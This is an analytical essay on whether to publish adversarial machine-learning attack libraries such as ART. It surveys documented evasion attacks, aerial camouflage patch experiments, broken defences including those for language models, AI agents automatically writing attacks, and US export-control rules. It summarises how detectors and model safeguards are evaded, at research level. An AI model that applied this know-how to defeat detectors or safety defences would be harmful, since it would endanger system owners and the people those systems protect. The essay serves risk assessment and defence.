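In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight cases that people had described as real or practical attacks. They took most of the cases from ATLAS, leaving out any that relied on human effort alone or had no other documentation, and added some well-known academic work. The grades in the table are based on their descriptions.

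| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers added strings to malware | Laboratory |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the model using data it left in emails, then used the copy to prepare an attack that evaded the real filter | Laboratory |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by sending it sentences | Laboratory |
| Face recognition | Researchers wore a printed patch on a hat | Laboratory |
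| Speaker verification | Researchers played a disruptive sound while speaking | Laboratory |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | No known attack on the model |
| Google and Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | Real dispute, no machine-learning attack |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks under stolen identities | Real attack |

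The tax case is the only crime on the list with a known victim. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live person responding to the camera, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They deceived a machine-learning model by looking like the people they impersonated, so they did not need PGD or adversarial patches.

Some ATLAS cases involve gradients. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that republishes ATLAS data, describes researchers who trained a substitute for an antimalware model and used gradients to alter malicious files until the substitute no longer flagged them. Most of the altered files got past the real product. In another case on the site, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team obtained a model and its data, prepared deceptive inputs offline and used them successfully against the live service. Both are laboratory demonstrations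 by people who meant no harm, but they are stronger evidence than a test on a public dataset because the targets were products in use.

Neither CERT nor Raff and colleagues trace any malicious attack to ART or another public attack library.

### How often attackers use gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), researchers from universities and industry looked for such attacks directly. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from the deep-learning system it used to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts.

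Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion tricks that had been known for decades. But they studied only pages the detector was unsure about, so their sample would have excluded any attack successful enough to make the detector confident that a phishing page was safe. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

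Apruzzese and colleagues also offered an economic explanation. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and skilled people can often guess their way past a model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. They also described Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block anyone who sends large numbers of queries, so an attacker may never reach the deep-learning model in the last layer.

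Research on other kinds of target supports this explanation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or send it queries, so the paper argues that blind changes to the traffic are the more practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best ones.

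Few companies are equipped to notice such an attack. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. They also cite interview studies in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. A company that has never heard of evasion attacks will probably record one as an ordinary error, so attacks may be more common than the low number of reported incidents suggests.

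The frequency of attacks matters because defences have a price. Raff and colleagues estimated when a robust model is worth having if it makes more ordinary mistakes than a normal one. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the normal model, none gets a special advantage against the robust one, and all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

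z = A · p

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and one input in every hundred is an attack, its owner can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a defence before the loss outweighs the benefit. At one attack in a thousand, the limit falls to about 0.1 points, but it rises to about 8.6 if a successful attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models for now, but make an exception for governments, whose opponents include other states with the resources to try many methods at once.

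### Hiding aircraft from a detector

Military interest centres on hiding objects from overhead cameras. HEART's documentation takes its example of vanishing aircraft from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022). Lian and colleagues optimised patches against ten detectors and added them digitally to aerial photographs, either on top of each plane or just beside it. They measured average precision, which reflects both how many planes a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Each detector's result on the original photographs was set at 100 per cent. The table gives results for six of the detectors, each tested with a patch made specifically for it.

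| Detector | Random noise on the plane | Patch on the plane | Patch beside the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 87.86 points, is the difference between YOLOv2's precision with random noise and its precision with the patch. YOLOv2 was the weakest detector, and the newest designs in the table kept more than half of their precision. These newer designs did worse when the patch lay beside the plane than when it covered part of it, possibly because they make more use of the surroundings.

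A patch made for one detector may have little effect on another. The patch for YOLOv2 left Swin Transformer at 86.0 per cent, only three points below the result for random noise. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the other side uses can't expect the best results in the table.

Lian and colleagues also tested their patches in physical form. They photographed patches and placed them on aerial images, then photographed model aircraft from various angles and distances. The detector missed some planes entirely, but they reported only individual examples, not an overall success rate. They used no full-sized aircraft, so the work counts as a laboratory demonstration. They wrote that the method would extend to other objects, such as ships, but tested it only on aircraft.

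A patch hides an object partly by covering it. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, working at a research institute in Abu Dhabi, measured this effect in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024). They digitally placed patches on vehicles in drone photographs, each covering a fifth of the box around the vehicle. Across seven detectors, the adversarial patches hid 84 per cent of the vehicles that the detectors had previously found, while plain grey patches of the same size hid 53 per cent. An army could therefore get more than half of the effect with a sheet of grey paper, at least against these detectors. HEART advises testers to make a similar comparison by masking or blurring the area under the patch.

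### What survives outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), from two Australian universities, tested printed patches outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They trained a YOLOv3 detector to find cars from above and optimised the patches with full knowledge of the detector. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of about one square metre for the car's roof. The other was three long strips on the ground around the car, and the driver could park between them.

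They measured the detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that an object is at a given place. The table shows the average percentage by which printed patches reduced this score for parked cars.

| Car and light | Roof patch, street | Ground strips, street | Roof patch, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | 74.9 | 57.1 | 49.1 |
| White, sun | 71.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Grey, shade | 74.5 | – | – |
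| White, shade | 80.3 | – | – |
| Blue, shade | – | – | 79.2 |

In the digital tests, the roof patch had reduced scores by 71 per cent in the street and 88 per cent in the car park, and the ground strips had reduced them by 81 per cent. When printed, the roof patch lost none of its effect in the street, while the strips lost between a third and two thirds of theirs. Movement made little difference, since the roof patch still cut the scores of moving cars by 66 and 71 per cent.

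Du and colleagues filmed two cars in sunlight at both sites, and these cars were much harder to hide in the car park. Greater distance may be the reason, but the camera, the surroundings and the patch also changed. A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car. The detector reported anything that scored above 0.5, and cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patches. A 25 per cent reduction from 0.9 leaves about 0.67, so the detector would still report the car.

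Du and colleagues didn't print any random patterns for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns had reduced scores in the car park by 51 per cent, more than the optimised patches achieved there in sunlight. It is therefore unclear from the outdoor results how much of the effect came from the design of the patch and how much from covering the roof. The experiment also involved only three cars. It produced thousands of video frames, but frames of the same car on the same day are nearly identical.

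The sun and shade in this experiment were real, but the rain, fog and snow were digital effects. The simulated weather reduced the effect of the optimised patches by about ten percentage points, to between 62 and 77 per cent. Bad weather also makes a detector worse at finding cars that have no patch. Woo and Lee (2026) found in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that simulated weather alone reduced a similar detector's mean average precision from 56 to 34 per cent.

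Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the experiment and added a design with strips on only two sides of the car. In clear conditions, their patches reduced the detector's precision from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11 per cent, while random patterns reduced it to between 20 and 40 per cent. Like Du and colleagues, they concluded that training a patch on simulated weather doesn't improve it. That is true for objectness scores, which the weather-trained patches reduced less, but those patches reduced precision more in all six comparisons. An attacker who wants a car to go undetected would probably care more about precision.

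The paper also presents outdoor results, but they come from Du and colleagues' experiment. The table cites their work and reports the same values and numbers of video frames. Counting the two papers as independent evidence would overstate how often patches have worked outdoors.

These cameras were also far closer than a satellite would be. A drone's video adds compression and motion blur. *The Impact of Real-World Drone Conditions* (2026), a student project with advisers from the US defence laboratory MIT Lincoln, set out to test these effects on a live video stream.

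### Patches that give themselves away

A patch that fools one detector can be detected by another. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, tested this for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from two academic papers onto 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions. He used these tiles to train a detector to find the patches, then tested it on 1,029 others. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed patches and false alarms, was 0.999 out of 1.

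Van Etten questioned whether patches that are so easy to detect should be called camouflage. An analyst who sees a patch on an airfield knows that somebody is trying to hide something and where to look. But he tested his detector on the same ten patches it was trained on, so a new design might escape it. An attacker who knew about such a detector could also mount an adaptive attack by optimising a patch against both models at once. Van Etten planned to study stealthier patches next.

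This was a digital laboratory test. Van Etten printed nothing, and he didn't measure whether the patches hid any aircraft.

### Use by foreign armed forces

The aircraft study that HEART cites came from four researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, a Chinese university known for aerospace and defence research. China's national science foundation and a government fund for universities paid for the work. In a follow-up paper, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the same group placed the disruptive pattern around the target instead of on it.

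This is good evidence that researchers at a university with defence interests can make such patches, but not that the Chinese armed forces use them. It also does not connect ART to the work. The only software Lian and colleagues name is the general machine-learning platform PyTorch and public code for the detectors, and they wrote and published their own attack. The documented transfer in this case is from China to the United States, where a tool for military testers now uses the Chinese results as teaching material.

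Western researchers with defence connections have studied the same problem. Van Etten started from a 2020 paper by den Hollander and colleagues, which tested simulated patches against aircraft detectors and appeared in a conference volume on defence applications of AI. Several countries therefore probably know that patches can work, whether or not any has used one in the field.

Evidence that a foreign force uses ART would have to be more specific. A paper from a military academy that names the library in its methods would show that military researchers had used it. A purchasing document or training manual would be evidence of use beyond research. A patch recovered from a battlefield would prove a real attack, but probably wouldn't identify the software, because different programs can solve the same optimisation problem and the printed pattern doesn't show which one was used. Armed forces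 also have good reason to keep successful camouflage secret, so a lack of published cases is weaker evidence against military use than against criminal use.

### The comparison with ordinary hacking tools

Conventional security has a longer history of publishing tools that serve both attackers and defenders. A well-known example is Mimikatz, a free program that extracts Windows passwords from a computer's memory. Its author published it to demonstrate a weakness, and testers use it to check networks, but the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017 used a modified version to spread. ART's defensive purpose does not guarantee that it will stay out of serious attacks.

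But investigators can trace Mimikatz much more easily than they could trace ART. An intruder has to run a password extractor on the victim's computer, where analysts may find the program or recognise its code inside other malware, and then count how often it appears. An attack library runs on the attacker's own computer, and the victim only receives an altered file or sees an altered scene. Black-box attacks that send many queries leave records with the target's owner, but these show what the attacker sent and may not reveal which program produced it. So even if criminals used ART as often as they use Mimikatz, investigators would find far fewer cases.

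The tools also differ in how easily an attacker can reuse them. A conventional exploit usually works on every computer with the same unpatched flaw. Lian and colleagues' patches lost much of their effect when the detector changed, so an attacker may have to repeat the work for each target. The Cylance bypass was closer to a conventional exploit, because one list of strings worked on many malicious files and every customer had the same model.

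Flaws are also harder to fix in machine learning than in ordinary software. A software company can often remove a flaw completely by correcting a few lines of code, but even after Cylance's patch, CERT advised customers to keep other layers of protection in case similar tricks still worked.

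## Weighing the effect of release on defenders and attackers

A decision about release should weigh the marginal risk, which is the damage people could do with the release minus the damage they could already do without it. Another copy of PGD adds very little risk, because the method has been public since 2017 and several libraries include it. Benefits should be measured the same way. A company that already tests its models with CleverHans gains little from another copy of PGD.

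Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke this comparison into factors. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay drew on reasoning from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this reasoning applies to AI. They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. But most of their AI examples concern fake text and fake voices, and an adversarial library differs from these on several factors.

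### What attackers could get anyway

Attackers may work out a method themselves or get it from each other. This favours releasing the standard attacks in ART, because the papers give the equations, and the group in Xi'an whose aircraft patches appear in HEART's guide wrote its own attack. The argument is weaker for an attack tuned to one army's sensor, because an outsider would need the sensor, its model or a close substitute to develop it, and few people have any of these.

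Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by how much it helps the most capable attackers. A state laboratory can manage without ART, but ART may still help a criminal who has only a laptop.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe would set this argument aside and have researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise, every laboratory can excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

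Their rule matters more for new attacks than for old ones. If the few groups that could produce a new attack all held it back, most attackers would not have it. No such agreement could withdraw PGD, which is already on many computers. A maintainer can therefore compare an old method with what is already public, and a new one with what would be public if everyone in the field also held back.

### How much skill the release replaces

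Attackers also have to understand a release and put it to use. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply knowledge but could not have discovered it, and who therefore gain most from publication. Releasing code extends this zone to beginners, who could not rebuild the program from the paper as an expert could. The least skilled are "script kiddies", who run other people's attacks without understanding them.

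ART saves its users the work of writing and debugging an attack, which is valuable because much research code doesn't run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defences with public code for *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of AI agents, and could reproduce only 46 of them. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. Attack code from the same laboratories presumably has the same problems, whereas a maintained library keeps working.

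Someone using ART must still supply the target model or a good substitute, suitable images and, for a patch, a way to print and place it. A finished patch file for a detector in use would be much closer to the script-kiddie case, because the attacker would only have to print and place it.

Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability and give the example of Grover, a model that can both write fake news articles and detect them. When its developers removed the articles it detected, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker could use a public adversarial patch detector in the same way, discarding every patch it flags.

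### Whether defenders can act on it

A release can alert defenders to a problem or give them a tool they can use. Another evasion attack has little value as an alert, since researchers have known about evasion for more than a decade. Its value as a tool depends on the defender. Large technology companies employ people who can write attacks, so the release only saves them time. A hospital or a small drone maker might not test its model without a free tool, and might not test it even with one, since few companies are ready to assign staff to this work.

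Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how much new effort a disclosure will bring to finding a solution. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, provide some direct evidence that shared attack material improves defences. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 kinds of patch and published 94,000 images containing them, compared with 1,011 images in APRICOT, the patch dataset released under GARD. Average precision rose by about 15 points when they used the new images to improve existing defences.

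For an armed force, it also matters who the defender is, because a release can favour defence overall without favouring the country that paid for it. If a foreign army uses ART's defence modules to harden its aircraft detector, that is a benefit under Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, because a defender is safer. The DoD may count it as a loss, because its own planes have become harder to hide.

### Why patching software is a poor comparison

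Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing software flaws usually works. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Once the maker has had time to prepare the patch, publishing the flaw does little harm and protects many users.

An adversarial weakness comes from what the whole model has learned, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Adversarial training, the best-known remedy, only partly works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* measured 47 per cent accuracy under attack for the defence of Mądry and colleagues, close to the figure they had reported. It also noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and that researchers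 had found it hard to apply the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Locks are a closer comparison. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least replace it for every customer at once, but an army with the same model in hundreds of drones has to retrain it, test it again and install it on each one.

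A defence also has to be fast enough for the equipment it protects. PAD, one of the best defences in Zheng and colleagues' tests, took about 30 seconds to process an image, which is too slow for a moving drone. NutNet protected systems that detect people about as well and took less than a tenth of a second per image.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism about AI applies less to adversarial libraries. They feared that misuse would exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update cannot change. ART attacks models, which their owners can retrain or replace. The weaknesses it exploits are therefore probably easier to fix than people's trust in familiar voices, though harder to fix than most software flaws.

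### The case for openness

Inventors of defences have repeatedly overestimated them by testing them against attacks that were too weak. Shared attack code lets other people check these defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* checked nine defences in 2018, all accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that an attack could not use. New attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to zero for four and to 5 and 9 per cent for the other two. They partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55 per cent. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training and kept 47 and 15 per cent accuracy.

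According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no inventors of new defences tried adaptive attacks on them in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. The inventors of one, k-Winners-Take-All, had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues started with a 400-step version from the public library Foolbox, saw that it was succeeding almost by chance, and went on to build a stronger attack. The defence turned out to cancel the protection that the network had gained from adversarial training.

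Defences against patches have fared little better. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed one pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning round in them. An undefended detector missed the wearer in 96 per cent of the images, and nine defended versions each did so in more than 64 per cent. Most of these defences were designed for smaller patches. In a digital test, one defence worked well at the usual patch size but gave no measurable protection when the patch was one and a half times as wide and the attacker had optimised it against the defence. Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks got past many of the patch defences they tested, although those with complex or random components held up comparatively well.

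The newest results concern AI agents that shop online by looking at web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used 60 pages to test two ways of cleaning up the images with little computation: compressing them and adding noise. The table lists the paper alongside two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

| Defence | Original or weaker test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
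| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (2020) | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| "The Odds are Odd", a detector of attacked images (2019) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Image compression for shopping agents (2026) | 40.0% accuracy | 8.3% accuracy |
| Added noise for shopping agents (2026) | 39.6% accuracy | 12.1% accuracy |

Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

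Some defences do survive strong attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image and then reconstruct it. One type had only masked its gradients and proved vulnerable. Another, which produces more realistic images, lost little accuracy under extensive adaptive attacks. A buyer who had seen only weak tests could have chosen the vulnerable type.

Shared tools can also create the false confidence they are meant to prevent. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, overestimated the robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, because it could not get useful gradients through them. The benefit of releasing attack code therefore depends on whether someone keeps it up to date and whether testers know when to distrust its results.

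These defences failed this often even though they had been peer reviewed and their code was open to inspection, so a secret defence that fewer people have tested deserves even less trust. A defence ministry could hire experts to attack its models in private, but those experts would have learned their skills on public code. HEART was made for military testers, yet it advises developers to release code and models so that others can analyse them. It also warns that a defence relying on secret randomness offers only security by obscurity.

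### The case for restraint

Attackers can use a new module on the day it appears, while the owner of a deployed system may need months to respond. Draper acknowledged part of this problem in his Open Source Initiative interview, saying that attackers constantly go after old systems without the latest defences. He proposed downloading new defences through ART. That could work for an online service, but an air force must test a new model before installing it in an aircraft's sensor.

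*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. An extra module may therefore give an attacker the method they were missing, but it gives a defender only one more test to pass.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a maintainer who holds back a module can still release it later. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows whether a release will do more good than harm, provided the people who need the module for testing can get it some other way.

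The main weakness in the case for restraint is that nobody has traced a malicious attack to one of these libraries. Most criminals seem to use easier methods. Advanced armed forces have reasons to deceive an enemy's models, but they can write their own software. The groups most likely to gain from a packaged attack are militias or small states that face an enemy's drones and have a few programmers but no machine-learning researchers. Restraint makes most sense for modules that would help such groups attack a model already in service.

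### What withholding achieves when agents write attack code

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published image defences on their own. They used 51 working implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from the Google course that GARD had helped to distribute. An attack counted as a success if it cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

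The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from March 2025, gave a best result of 21 per cent on the research code. By July, the final version reported 37 per cent for an ensemble of agents.

| Agent | Research code broken | Simplified code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
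| Best ensemble | 37% | 87% |

These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The March version gives a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, which is affordable both for an attacker and for a small company that wants to test its own model but can't pay for a specialist.

In March 2025 no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the machine-learning package TensorFlow. Obsolete software may accidentally protect some old military models in the same way, but this protection is unreliable because a library with wrappers for old packages, or a better agent, could overcome it.

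Withholding a library should achieve less if agents can write attacks by themselves, but there is evidence that agents still benefit from having one. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods, but did much worse without a curated library of earlier methods, even with internet access. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found in March 2025 that giving their agents the paper describing a successful attack made no significant difference. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that agents benefit more from a collection of working code than from a written description.

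For image models, a large collection of attacks is already public in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and its maintainers could not withdraw the existing copies. Withholding code can now affect only new methods, and the resulting delay will probably shrink as AI agents improve. But an agent that can write any attack in the literature would still lack facts about the target, such as which detector a drone carries, what images the detector was trained on and how the drone's camera distorts colours. Keeping these facts secret still protects the drone's owner, though only until an opponent captures a drone or finds a good substitute for its detector.

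### A worked example

Suppose a maintainer is considering two modules. One contains a standard attack on image classifiers, and the other an attack tuned to a particular sensor in military service. All the numbers here are invented to show the method. The two sides of the balance are:

marginal benefit = D · (1 − k) · r · g

marginal harm = A · (1 − c) · s · h

| Quantity | Standard attack | Attack on the fielded sensor |
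|---|---|---|
| D: owners who could test with the module | 1,000 | 10 |
| k: share of owners with an equivalent test anyway | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| r: share of the others who find and fix a weakness | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| g: loss avoided by each fix | $50,000 | $5 million |
| **Marginal benefit** | **$2 million** | **$3 million** |
| A: attackers who would try | 200 | 5 |
| c: chance that each could get the attack anyway | 0.95 | 0.2 |
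| s: chance of success for each of the others | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h: loss from each success | $1 million | $20 million |
| **Marginal harm** | **$1 million** | **$40 million** |

Releasing the standard attack produces a net gain of $1 million, and releasing the sensor attack a net loss of $37 million. The break-even point is the value of c at which benefit and harm are equal:

c* = 1 − (marginal benefit) / (A · s · h)

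For the standard attack, c* is 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. The maintainer estimated c at 0.95, so an error of five percentage points would eliminate the gain. Nobody has measured c for a real attack library, so such a small advantage is weak grounds for a decision. For the sensor attack, c* is 1 − 3/50, or 0.94. The maintainer's estimate was 0.2, and even at 0.9 the release would do more harm than good.

The repair rate matters just as much. If 5 per cent of the owners who newly test their models fixed a weakness, instead of 10 per cent, releasing the standard attack would only break even. Releasing the sensor attack would do more harm than good at any repair rate, because even if all three owners without an equivalent test fixed their sensors, the benefit would be $15 million and the harm $40 million. Since there are only ten owners, the developer could give them the attack privately and get most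 of the benefit without publishing it.

AI agents change several of these numbers at once. Suppose they halve the share of attackers, and of owners, who depend on the release of the standard attack. Then c rises to 0.975 and k to 0.8, and the harm falls to $500,000 and the benefit to $1 million. Release is still the better choice, but its net benefit halves to $500,000. If an agent with the library is also twice as likely to succeed as a person with the library, s doubles and the harm returns to $1 million. Release then only breaks even, unless agents also help more owners repair the weaknesses they find.

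## Clearing the code under export-control and defence release rules

A release that does more good than harm can still be illegal. The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most civilian goods and software, including those that also have military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the equipment, software and data on the US Munitions List. The DoD adds release rules for code it has paid for.

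Developers may need to check these rules long before they publish anything, because an export doesn't have to cross a border. Under the ITAR, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, giving controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as an export to every country where the colleague is or has been a citizen.

### Published software under the EAR

The EAR apply to everything in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* lists the exclusions, which include published software. The first check is therefore whether the code is published.

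*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), currently defines unclassified software as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Putting it on a public website is enough, and the owner may charge for it as long as anybody can buy it. ART meets this definition, so under the EAR its maintainers need no export licence and don't have to check who downloads it.

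A toolkit doesn't count as published if its owner posts it online but gives the password only to approved customers, or makes every user promise not to pass it on, even if thousands of people have the code.

The definition also covers some sharing before publication. A researcher can send a new algorithm to a foreign co-author or to a journal's reviewers if they intend to make it public once the journal accepts it.

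Two kinds of published software stay under the EAR: encryption software, unless its source code meets certain conditions, and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. One of the encryption conditions is that people who publish non-standard cryptography must tell the government where it is on the internet. An attack library doesn't need encryption, but a developer might add a home-made cipher to protect test results and forget the notice. A finished adversarial patch resembles a gun file because an attacker only has to print it, but the EAR have no similar rule for published patches.

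### Private versions of public code

The exclusion covers only the code that is public. Suppose a defence contractor downloads ART, adds a module and gives the result only to its customers. The original ART code remains outside the EAR, but the contractor's module is subject to the EAR. So is any part of HEART, or of a similar adaptation, that its developers keep private.

The contractor then has to check whether the module is on the Commerce Control List, which covers items that need a licence for at least some destinations. Software that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99. Exporters can usually send EAR99 software abroad without a licence, though not to an embargoed country or a company on a government blacklist. A contractor that skips this check because the product is "only ART" fails it.

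The EAR can also apply to foreign software that contains the module, generally when controlled US code makes up more than 25 per cent of the software's value, or more than 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations, such as Iran. If a French company builds a controlled module worth €60,000 into a €200,000 product, the module makes up 30 per cent of the value, so the company would need to follow the US rules when it exports the product.

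A private bug fix may therefore need a legal assessment even though ART's 74 public attacks need none. This makes sense as export law, because a licence can't keep people from getting what is already public. But a maintainer who passes the check learns nothing about how much risk the release would add. A developer can even take a private module out of the EAR by publishing it, if no other rule forbids publication.

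### Fundamental research

Universities often rely on another exclusion, which covers information and software that result from fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish its kind of results and the researchers have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion covers unfinished work, so a foreign doctoral student can help write a new defence before publication. GARD's university teams were well placed to use it because DARPA expected them to be free to publish.

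A laboratory fails this check if it lets a sponsor veto its papers or keep foreign students off the project, even if the restriction isn't in the contract. The University of Tennessee at Martin's guide *licenses and exclusions* warns that a private promise from the lead researcher to the sponsor may destroy the exclusion and expose both the researcher and the university to penalties.

### Controls on hacking tools

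The EAR also control some hacking tools, but these controls do not appear to cover attack libraries. They apply to software specially designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software", which evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protection, and then takes or changes data or makes a program carry out an outsider's instructions. PGD does none of this when it alters a photograph, because the computer still runs the model as its owner intended.

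A tool that rewrites malware until an antivirus model misses it would come closer to meeting the definition, because the malware may itself be intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* confirm that the EAR don't apply to the tool if it is public. If it is private, the developer has to classify it.

The controls on private tools cover programs for delivering and controlling exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but not an unpublished exploit by itself. A licence exception lets exporters send these programs to banks, insurers and hospitals in most countries. It generally excludes government users in countries such as China, and it never covers exports that the exporter knows will be used to break into a system without the owner's permission. A company would fail the check if it sent a private malware-delivery tool to a Chinese ministry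 without a licence.

### The 2020 control on geospatial software

One past control came much closer to the aircraft detectors that adversarial patches target. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) began to require a licence for exporting certain neural-network software for satellite and aerial imagery to any country except Canada. The entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, covers only software that does all of the following:

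- gives users a graphical interface for marking objects such as vehicles and houses in the imagery
- normalises the scale, colour and rotation of the marked examples
- trains a deep convolutional neural network to detect the object
- uses the trained network to find the object by matching rotational patterns

ART attacks and defends models of this kind, but it isn't a tool for labelling imagery, so it would not have met the description. It was outside the EAR anyway because it was published software. In 2021, a company would have failed the check by selling a closed program with all four features to a customer in Germany without a licence.

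The control was temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could extend it twice, for a year each time, while the United States asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to adopt it too. The bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the pandemic disrupted those talks. BIS used both extensions, and the second ended on 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a finding by a senior official and a public notice.

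The entry is still in the regulations, so a developer who overlooks its expiry date could think the control still applies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, gives the same date and lists no amendment since January 2022. The control has therefore almost certainly lapsed, which would make the software EAR99.

### When software counts as military

ITAR takes precedence over the EAR, so a developer who suspects that code is military has to settle that question before relying on any EAR exclusion.

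ITAR covers software that is described on the Munitions List or directly related to a defence article (an item on that list). It treats this software as technical data, along with information needed to design, build, operate, test or repair a defence article. General scientific and mathematical principles commonly taught in universities are exempt, so the equation for PGD is not technical data.

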